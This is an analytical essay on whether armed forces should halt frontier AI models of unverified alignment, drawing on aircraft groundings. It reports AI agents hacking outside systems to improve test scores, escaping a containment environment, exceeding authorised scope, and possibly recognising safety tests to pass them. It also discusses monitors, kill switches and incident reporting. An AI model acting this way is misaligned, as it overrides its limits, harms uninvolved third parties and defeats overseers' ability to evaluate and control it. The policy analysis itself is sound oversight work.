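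OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

This had little effect on customers, who kept using the models OpenAI had already released while it halted research and training. In 1994 Boscombe Down likewise stopped flying its own Chinooks while RAF squadrons kept flying theirs. The test pilots wanted the squadrons to stop too, whereas OpenAI maintained that its released products had the safeguards that the research runs lacked.

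OpenAI's new rule for alarms is stricter than most military practice. When its monitors issue their most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. Whoever wants to continue bears the burden of proof, just as a British duty holder must demonstrate that a risk is tolerable. The rule is practical for OpenAI because a paused training run harms nobody outside the company. Each false alarm would do much more harm if a commander had to switch off an intelligence tool within half an hour during a battle.

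No outside authority ordered these halts or decided when they ended. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The NSA tests new models under a 2 June executive order, but developers take part voluntarily. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices and that the company called the suit unfair.

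### The Pentagon's portal kept growing

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, starting with only Google's Gemini. Hegseth wrote to the workforce that AI should be a teammate and part of everyone's "battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Two months after the launch, more than a million people had used the portal (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By June the figure was 1.5 million, about half of the department's three million personnel (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). At least the first figure counts everyone who has ever logged in, so regular use may be much lower.

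On 26 August OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the model family made by Elon Musk's xAI, to its generative AI portal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that an official said of the launch that the department was "moving at wartime speed" and wanted to avoid depending on one supplier.

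The decision was probably less careless than the five days between those dates suggest. Work on a military version of ChatGPT had begun in February, and the Pentagon tested it for months. One agency built a separate environment for the model, while the NSA looked for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out, a former defence official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In June an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July, so it came almost two months late. Extra checks after the Hugging Face breach could explain some of the delay, but the process, which the former official called "arduous", could also simply have been slow.

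A model also has much less opportunity to do harm in the portal than it had in OpenAI's hacking tests. Staff can use the portal only for unclassified work, mostly planning, policy, logistics and paperwork. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use OpenAI's models in combat. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon prohibit using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic had lost its place over very similar terms.

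Waiting another month for ChatGPT would have done little harm, because Gemini already did similar work on the portal. The Pentagon could have used that month to study two reports, of 37 and 91 pages, on how OpenAI's agents had misbehaved. The MOD kept its Chinook HC3s in storage for years even though soldiers badly needed helicopters. The Pentagon had a working substitute for ChatGPT and fresh evidence about OpenAI's models, but it still went ahead with the new system, almost two months later than OpenAI had expected.

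The Pentagon had also wanted a model that would seldom refuse. Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document through a lawsuit and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it sought "minimal refusal rates" from the military version of OpenAI's model. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not it was signed, the department asked for minimal refusals at some stage. Fewer refusals of office workers' harmless requests would be an improvement. But the agents that declined to join the hacking in July were also refusing, and training a model to refuse less could reduce both kinds of refusal.

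### Agents in military hands

The portal has mostly offered chat so far, but the incidents of 2026 involved agents, which the armed forces are also building. On 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an Air Force captain was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. In November the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force said that an agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut the time needed for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that his team builds such tools on GenAI.mil and Maven.

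Savings like that will make a later halt harder. Suppose a unit does the task once a month and assigns the 85 hours it saves to other duties. If commanders withdraw the agent a year later, the unit has to find those hours again, and the people who knew how to do the work by hand may have moved on. The Chinook squadrons were in this position in 1993, when they had already sent their old helicopters away.

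It is less clear whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, and published the results on 14 October. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, although a 2021 departmental memo calls for it. Four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

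Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring matters more for an AI model than for a helicopter, because someone will always notice a crash. OpenAI had every reason to watch its own agents, but it took nearly two months to learn that one had entered a government portal in Australia.

### No known halt over a model's behaviour

Governments reacted to the incidents mostly by investigating or asking questions. Australia set up a taskforce to decide whether its procedures could cope with AI-related intrusions. President Trump agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers, then said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. On 27 October Anthropic announced a deal that gives federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount on Claude. The company says that about 500 government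 organisations in the United States now use it, and that weekly users of its government version have grown eightfold since February, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Nobody has independently verified those figures.

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no case of a military or government that stopped using a frontier model because of the model's behavior. The Pentagon's removal of Claude does not count, because it concerned terms of use. The late arrival of ChatGPT does not count either, unless someone shows that officials delayed it because of the July breach.

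The lack of public reports is decent evidence that no halt took place across a whole department. The removal of Claude led to memos, two lawsuits and months of reporting, and a halt on safety grounds would probably have drawn at least as much attention. The evidence is weaker for smaller decisions, because a commander could have blocked an agent on a classified network, or told a unit to go back to doing a task by hand, without the press finding out. Most of the published information also concerns the United States, where the Pentagon announces its AI launches and faces congressional auditors and lawsuits over its records. It would be much harder to detect an ally quietly dropping a model.

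## Whether unverified alignment could justify a halt

Nobody has reported an armed force that stopped using a frontier model because of the model's behaviour. But commanders have grounded aircraft they relied on without knowing what was wrong, and those precedents support an argument that they should be ready to ground a model too. It has four premises:

1. Armed forces halt equipment they rely on when a danger is credible, even if nobody can explain it.
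2. Unverified alignment is a danger of that kind.
3. Somebody has the authority to halt a model and can state the release conditions.
4. The force can do without the model for as long as verification takes.

If all four hold, a defence ministry that treated AI models as it treats aircraft would be prepared to withdraw a model whose alignment nobody could verify. The argument is only about consistency and does not show that the aircraft groundings were wise.

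### Dangers that nobody could explain

The record supports the claim about credible dangers if "credible" means that something has visibly gone wrong. The Air Force grounded the F-22 because its pilots were falling ill, and NAVAIR grounded the Osprey because a gear in a gearbox had broken, though nobody knew why in either case.

Officials who had only doubts about a system's safety stopped short of grounding it. When Boscombe Down could not verify the Chinook HC2's engine software, the MOD capped the helicopter's weight and put it into service. The SRAM-A missile is the best counterexample, since Cheney withdrew it because of the risk of an accident that had never happened, but by then giving it up meant losing little.

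These cases also show only what commanders have sometimes done, so they are a poor basis for predicting a halt.

### A doubt about every model and evidence about a few

Unverified alignment is a lack of assurance that applies to every frontier model at all times, so a commander cannot use it to decide which model to stop, or to explain why to stop it this month and not last month. The incidents of 2026 are evidence of danger, but they involved particular models doing particular tasks. Their relevance to a model in military use depends on how similar the cases are.

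| What officials know | Closest aircraft precedent | What the armed forces did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify the model's alignment | Chinook HC2, 1993 | Limited its weight and put it into service |
| A closely related model has misbehaved | F-15E, 2007, after an older F-15 broke up | Grounded it for 10 days to inspect it |
| The model has misbehaved in military use, and nobody knows why | F-22, 2011 | Grounded it for about 4½ months |

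Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's models belongs in the middle row. The Pentagon's portal offers a version of ChatGPT, and other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The Air Force grounded the F-15E while it was flying combat missions, only because it shared much of its structure with the jet that broke up. That is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a halt, but mechanics could clear an F-15E in about 13 hours, and nobody has an equivalent inspection for a model.

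People also disagree about what to conclude from the break-ins. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes a commenter called vogel, who thinks observers are confusing whether a hacker could use the same abilities on purpose with whether the models have harmful goals of their own. Vogel says yes to the first and doubts the second. Other commenters compare the Hugging Face breach to addiction, likening the model to a person who behaves well by staying out of situations in which they would do harm.

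For a commander, this changes which uses of a model the evidence covers. An agent that hacks strangers to improve its test score is misaligned by any useful definition, whatever the cause. But if it does so only when a task is nearly impossible and a score depends on it, a military unit that sets agents to break into well-defended networks is recreating July's conditions, while an office that uses them to draft letters is not. The evidence could then justify halting agents in the unit while letting the office keep using them.

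### Who could ground a model

Hegseth and Davies showed in 2026 that a defence secretary and a chief information officer can order a model out of every Pentagon system, and a commander can presumably stop using one in a single unit. But the Pentagon has no counterpart to NAVAIR for AI, with engineers who must clear every model and could ground one solely because they had lost confidence in it.

Its closest substitute is the 2021 memo on responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the Pentagon's AI projects, pointed out that it is only a memo, not a department instruction, KJZZ reported. GAO also found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the empty posts in the office that teaches the memo's principles.

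In some cases, the military's software safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, could force a decision about whether to accept the risk of an unverified model. If a program let a frontier model control something lethal, with nobody able to step in, engineers would have to analyse the design and code in depth or record the risk as High. They cannot do that analysis on billions of trained parameters, so the risk would stay High. This would not ground the model, but the service's top acquisition official would have to accept the risk in writing. A model that only summarises reports for analysts would probably get a lower rating, and a more junior official would sign.

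Britain has a stronger rule, under which duty holders should stop routine flying when they cannot show that a known risk to life is tolerable. If the MOD appointed a duty holder for AI models, that person could halt a model's use for lack of assurance alone. They could also conclude that the burden of a halt would far outweigh the safety gained. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner in the Nimrod case should have recognised this about grounding the aircraft.

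### What would count as fixed

Mechanics can replace a cracked gear on a grounded aircraft, but a developer who retrains a misbehaving model produces a different model. If the new model passes the test that the old one failed, it may have learned only to recognise the test. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases for models that might be capable of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic argued that a developer must consider whether such a model would deliberately undermine the evaluations used to show that it is safe.

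American agencies have since written release conditions that avoid the problem. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an organisation should do the following before it restarts:

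- rebuild the system from verified copies and patch or report whatever weaknesses the agent exploited
- confirm that monitoring, access limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
- record who decided to restart and what risk they accepted

If the incident happened during training, the repair should also avoid teaching the model to hide the behaviour better.

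Every item on that list is about containing the model. An organisation could meet all of them within weeks without learning whether the model is aligned, as OpenAI did when it ended its 11-day pause on similar terms. The Osprey likewise returned to flight in March 2024 with new limits but no known root cause.

So an official can state release conditions for a model if containment is enough. But the agencies' definition of an incident covers only actions that nobody instructed. It excludes an agent that obeys commands an enemy has hidden in a document, because that agent counts as instructed. A commander would have at least as much reason to fear this as an uninstructed action.

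### Doing without the model

Nobody can say how long it would take to verify a model's alignment, because nobody knows how to do it. The B-2's 159-day grounding was the longest that ended with a whole fleet back in the air, and its investigators had a damaged bomber to examine. A halt that lasted until someone verified alignment would be more like the storage of eight Chinook HC3s, which waited about eight years, until the MOD replaced the software nobody could check, although no squadron was flying HC3s when that wait began. The fourth premise is therefore false if verification means proving alignment, and plausible if it means checking containment.

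*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how developers could limit or withdraw models after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. The paper warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw models as customers build on them, and the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude fits that warning.

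Replacing Claude was also possible only because other companies' models were acceptable. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power. Its developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they could do the same. The developer also urges its rivals to keep offline any existing model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as the one it shut down. A defence ministry that followed the same reasoning would lose most of its substitutes along with the model it was worried about.

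### How models differ from aircraft

All copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in one is present in all of them. Engineers cannot separate safer copies from riskier ones the way they did with Ospreys, which is a strong reason to halt every copy if they halt any. They can only sort copies by use, because a copy that can reach the internet and run code is more dangerous than one that answers questions in a chat window.

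Passing safety tests is also weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise the tests. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass 5% of the time, passing cuts the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model recognises most of the tests and passes 90% of the time, passing cuts the chance only to about 9%.

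Records of real use are better evidence, and models accumulate them faster than any aircraft can. About 1.5 million people had used the Pentagon's portal by June 2026. If each had spent two hours with the same model, it would have accumulated three million hours of use, which would take the RAF's rebuilt Chinooks about 300 years. But users have to notice the failures. They can miss a slanted summary, and a misaligned model might behave well in office work but not in a war.

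Aircrew are at risk when their aircraft fails, and in 2017 the Navy halted flights of its T-45 trainers after instructors refused to fly them. An AI model may harm people who have never used it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. In a war, it could harm civilians near a wrongly chosen target. Users at the Pentagon saw the convenience of Claude and little of the risk, and some resisted giving it up. An armed force therefore cannot count on its AI users to demand a halt, and someone else would have to represent the people at risk.

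Developers replace models within months, whereas the Marine Corps plans to fly the Osprey until at least 2055. This makes a halt less disruptive, because a ministry can wait for the next model instead of a repair. But the replacement has no service record and may have new faults. Investigators also may not finish explaining a model's behaviour until everyone has stopped using it.

Some officials would also object that rivals will not stop. The retired official who compared giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament was making this point, and it belongs in C, the cost of doing without the system. How much it adds to C depends on what the model does. An army that stops using agents to find flaws in enemy networks may lose ground to one that continues, but it may gain an advantage if it stops trusting a model that invents intelligence while a rival keeps using a similar one.

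### A command that relies on one model

A hypothetical case shows how these differences affect the rule p × L > C. Analysts in a military command use a frontier model to summarise intelligence, which is worth $40 million a month. Agents built on the same model maintain the command's networks, which is worth another $10 million. A serious incident, such as sabotage of a network in wartime or a false summary that leads to a strike on the wrong target, would cost $2 billion. The model has worked for a year without a serious incident.

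Halting the system would cost $50 million a month, so the rule favours a halt if the chance of a serious incident is above 2.5% a month. The clean year does not show whether the true figure is above or below that. A chance of 22% a month would still produce a clean year one time in 20, and the true chance could also be one in a million. Officials might dispute the estimates of the loss and the cost, but even if both were wrong by a factor of two, the break-even point would stay between about 0.6% and 10%, a far narrower range than the uncertainty about p.

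A halt would reduce this uncertainty very little, since nobody knows how to inspect the model for misalignment.

The command could also stop the agents and let the analysts continue. That would cost $10 million a month, and its benefit depends on how much of the danger comes from the agents. The table gives the expected monthly cost of each choice in millions of dollars, assuming that a full halt removes all the risk.

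| Chance of an incident each month | Carry on | Halt the model | Stop only the agents, if they cause 90% of the risk | Stop only the agents, if they cause 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 50 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 50 | 12 | 28 |
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| 22% | 440 | 50 | 54 | 406 |

If the agents cause most of the risk, stopping them has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.6% and 20%, so the command can be badly wrong about p and still choose correctly. If the summaries cause most of the risk, stopping the agents never has the lowest expected loss, and the decision depends entirely on whether p is above 2.5%, which the command cannot tell. The officials most need to find out which use causes most of the risk, and that is easier to investigate than whether the model is aligned.

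Switching to another company's model would help only if the doubt were specific to the first model. Suppose switching costs $5 million a month in lost quality. If the evidence of danger concerns only the original model, that is a cheap way to avoid the danger. If nobody can verify either model and both are equally likely to cause an incident, switching costs $5 million a month more than carrying on, whatever p is.

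### Whether incidents will force a withdrawal

People who expect incidents to force a withdrawal argue that the evidence will become clearer as models become more capable, and that a halt with stated conditions will attract more support than an open-ended one. American politics has moved in their direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are promising investigations of AI companies. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though the question combined the two, so some may have cared mostly about data centres.

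The events of 2026 are a problem for this view, since the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its portal despite the break-ins. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. Defenders of the view can reply that the break-ins happened in developers' tests and that no military has yet had such a failure in its own systems.

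Those who expect use to continue think the shock of each incident will fade as people find reasons to carry on. They suspect that rules promising a halt may be popular only because those who would have to stop are betting that the rules will never apply to them. The Osprey's record fits this view, since its program office left known gear faults open for years. But written rules did take effect when they became inconvenient, for OpenAI in August 2026 and for the Nimrods in 2009.

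Neither group has much evidence about armed forces and AI, because there has been no test yet. The groundings suggest that steady, familiar risks rarely lead to a halt, while sudden, unexplained failures sometimes do. More reports of test agents misbehaving may therefore change little, as people get used to them. A single unexplained failure that caused casualties on a military network could well halt a model's use within days.

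### Deciding on a trigger in advance

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide before an incident what would make them act. They list responses that range from blocking individual users, through limiting a model's features and uses, to a full shutdown. They recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe responses, partly because staff start to ignore alarms that are usually false. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the recommendation and adds that such thresholds need continuous logging and monitoring.

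The invented model that stole computing power shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. When customers marked more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory, the system automatically cut off nearly everyone. The trigger worked because the theft filled customers' screens with irrelevant text. A model that gave good answers while it did something else would not have set it off.

A military trigger should therefore depend on actions that monitors can check, such as an agent reaching a network outside its task, rather than on user satisfaction. Such triggers will miss some kinds of misalignment, but they spare commanders from arguing over p when they are least inclined to do so. They are also easier to agree on before a force relies on a model, as the MOD learned with the Chinook.

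### Giving people the power to stop

The paper's examples of stand-down authority come from other industries. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. In Covid-19 trials, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused when participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was the cause. Independent boards then investigated and advised on restarting, and regulators had to agree. Letting many people trigger a stop but requiring outside approval to restart would suit AI models, because the person who notices a problem may be a junior analyst, while the commander who wants the model back may be the worst judge of whether it is safe.

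It would also be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial, and a commander in a war could not wait for anything similar. An emergency exemption like the B-2's, granted at a high level, would solve most of that problem.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create a shutdown power outside the Pentagon. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured testing, so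 it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI supports a requirement for "effective shutdown controls", while Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant, Broadband Breakfast reported. She is probably right about armed forces. Until it stopped using Claude in October 2026, the Pentagon ran its own copies and could have shut them down at any time. But no official had a duty to do so, and the people who used them had no fallback. The companies that host the models could provide a second way to switch them off, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for civilian models.

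### Reporting incidents

Anyone who could order a halt needs to hear about the evidence first. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed that the Pentagon require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report it. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying model behaviour after discovering that it was material. They would also have to disclose earlier cases of models evading safeguards or acting on their own, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

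The seven-day rule would have helped with the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI learned of in August and disclosed to Australia on 10 September, at least ten days later. It would have done less about the warning signs OpenAI missed in May, because the seven days start only when a company decides the behaviour matters. As Vincent describes it, the bill also has no rule for what the Pentagon must do with a report, so a warning could stall on its way to commanders, as the Osprey's gearbox findings did.

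Several writers see civil aviation as a better model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. Aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators apart. Without that separation, the paper argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Kris Shrishak's *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss: Look to the Skies*, cited in *Certified Safe* (2024), also draws on aviation.

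Supporters of the comparison admit that it has limits. *Beyond Training* cites the researcher Vermeer's view that earlier technologies offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says aviation's software rules grew out of lessons from past failures, but argues that developers of frontier models need a duty of care that goes beyond the risks of a particular deployment. The breaches of 2026 support this argument, since the worst of them came from tests rather than products.

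The lessons these writers take from aviation are more about reporting, liability and certification than about when to ground a fleet. Military aviation also lacks some of the independence they admire in civil aviation, because the service that needs the aircraft often investigates the crash. A defence ministry that investigated AI failures the same way would have the same weakness.

### Rehearsing life without the model

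Of these proposals, a tested fallback would probably do most to make a halt possible, because it lowers C directly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require one wherever an interruption could cause serious harm. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. They add that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's role in the first place.

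Suppose analysts in the invented command practise enough without the model to recover $30 million of the $40 million that its summaries are worth. A full halt then costs $20 million a month instead of $50 million, and is better than continuing to use the model once the chance of an incident exceeds 1% instead of 2.5%. One day of practice a month would cost at most about $1.7 million. That is a small amount, but the command would pay it every month and benefit only if something went wrong.

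American agencies have begun planning for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes a federal plan to add AI failures to existing emergency procedures so that critical services suffer as little as possible. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft plan for AI security incidents. But a tabletop exercise is a discussion, so it does not show whether analysts can still do their jobs without the model. A commander could test this by turning the model off for a day.

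### A limit instead of a halt

Restricted use is more likely than a halt, as in the example of the invented command, because commanders can remove the functions that worry them most and keep most of the value without settling whether the model is aligned. The MOD restricted the Chinook HC2 with a weight cap, and NAVAIR restricted the Osprey with its 30-minute rule. Commanders could similarly remove a model's internet access, stop it from changing other systems, or allow it only for work that a person checks.

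There are two reasons not to rely too much on restricting a model's access and actions. The July agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to hold them, so a limit on what a model can reach is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Limits on actions also do little to prevent harm from a model's advice. An analyst who reads a thousand summaries a day cannot check them all against the sources, and if the model were subtly distorting them, the harm would continue even if every restriction on agents and internet access worked perfectly.
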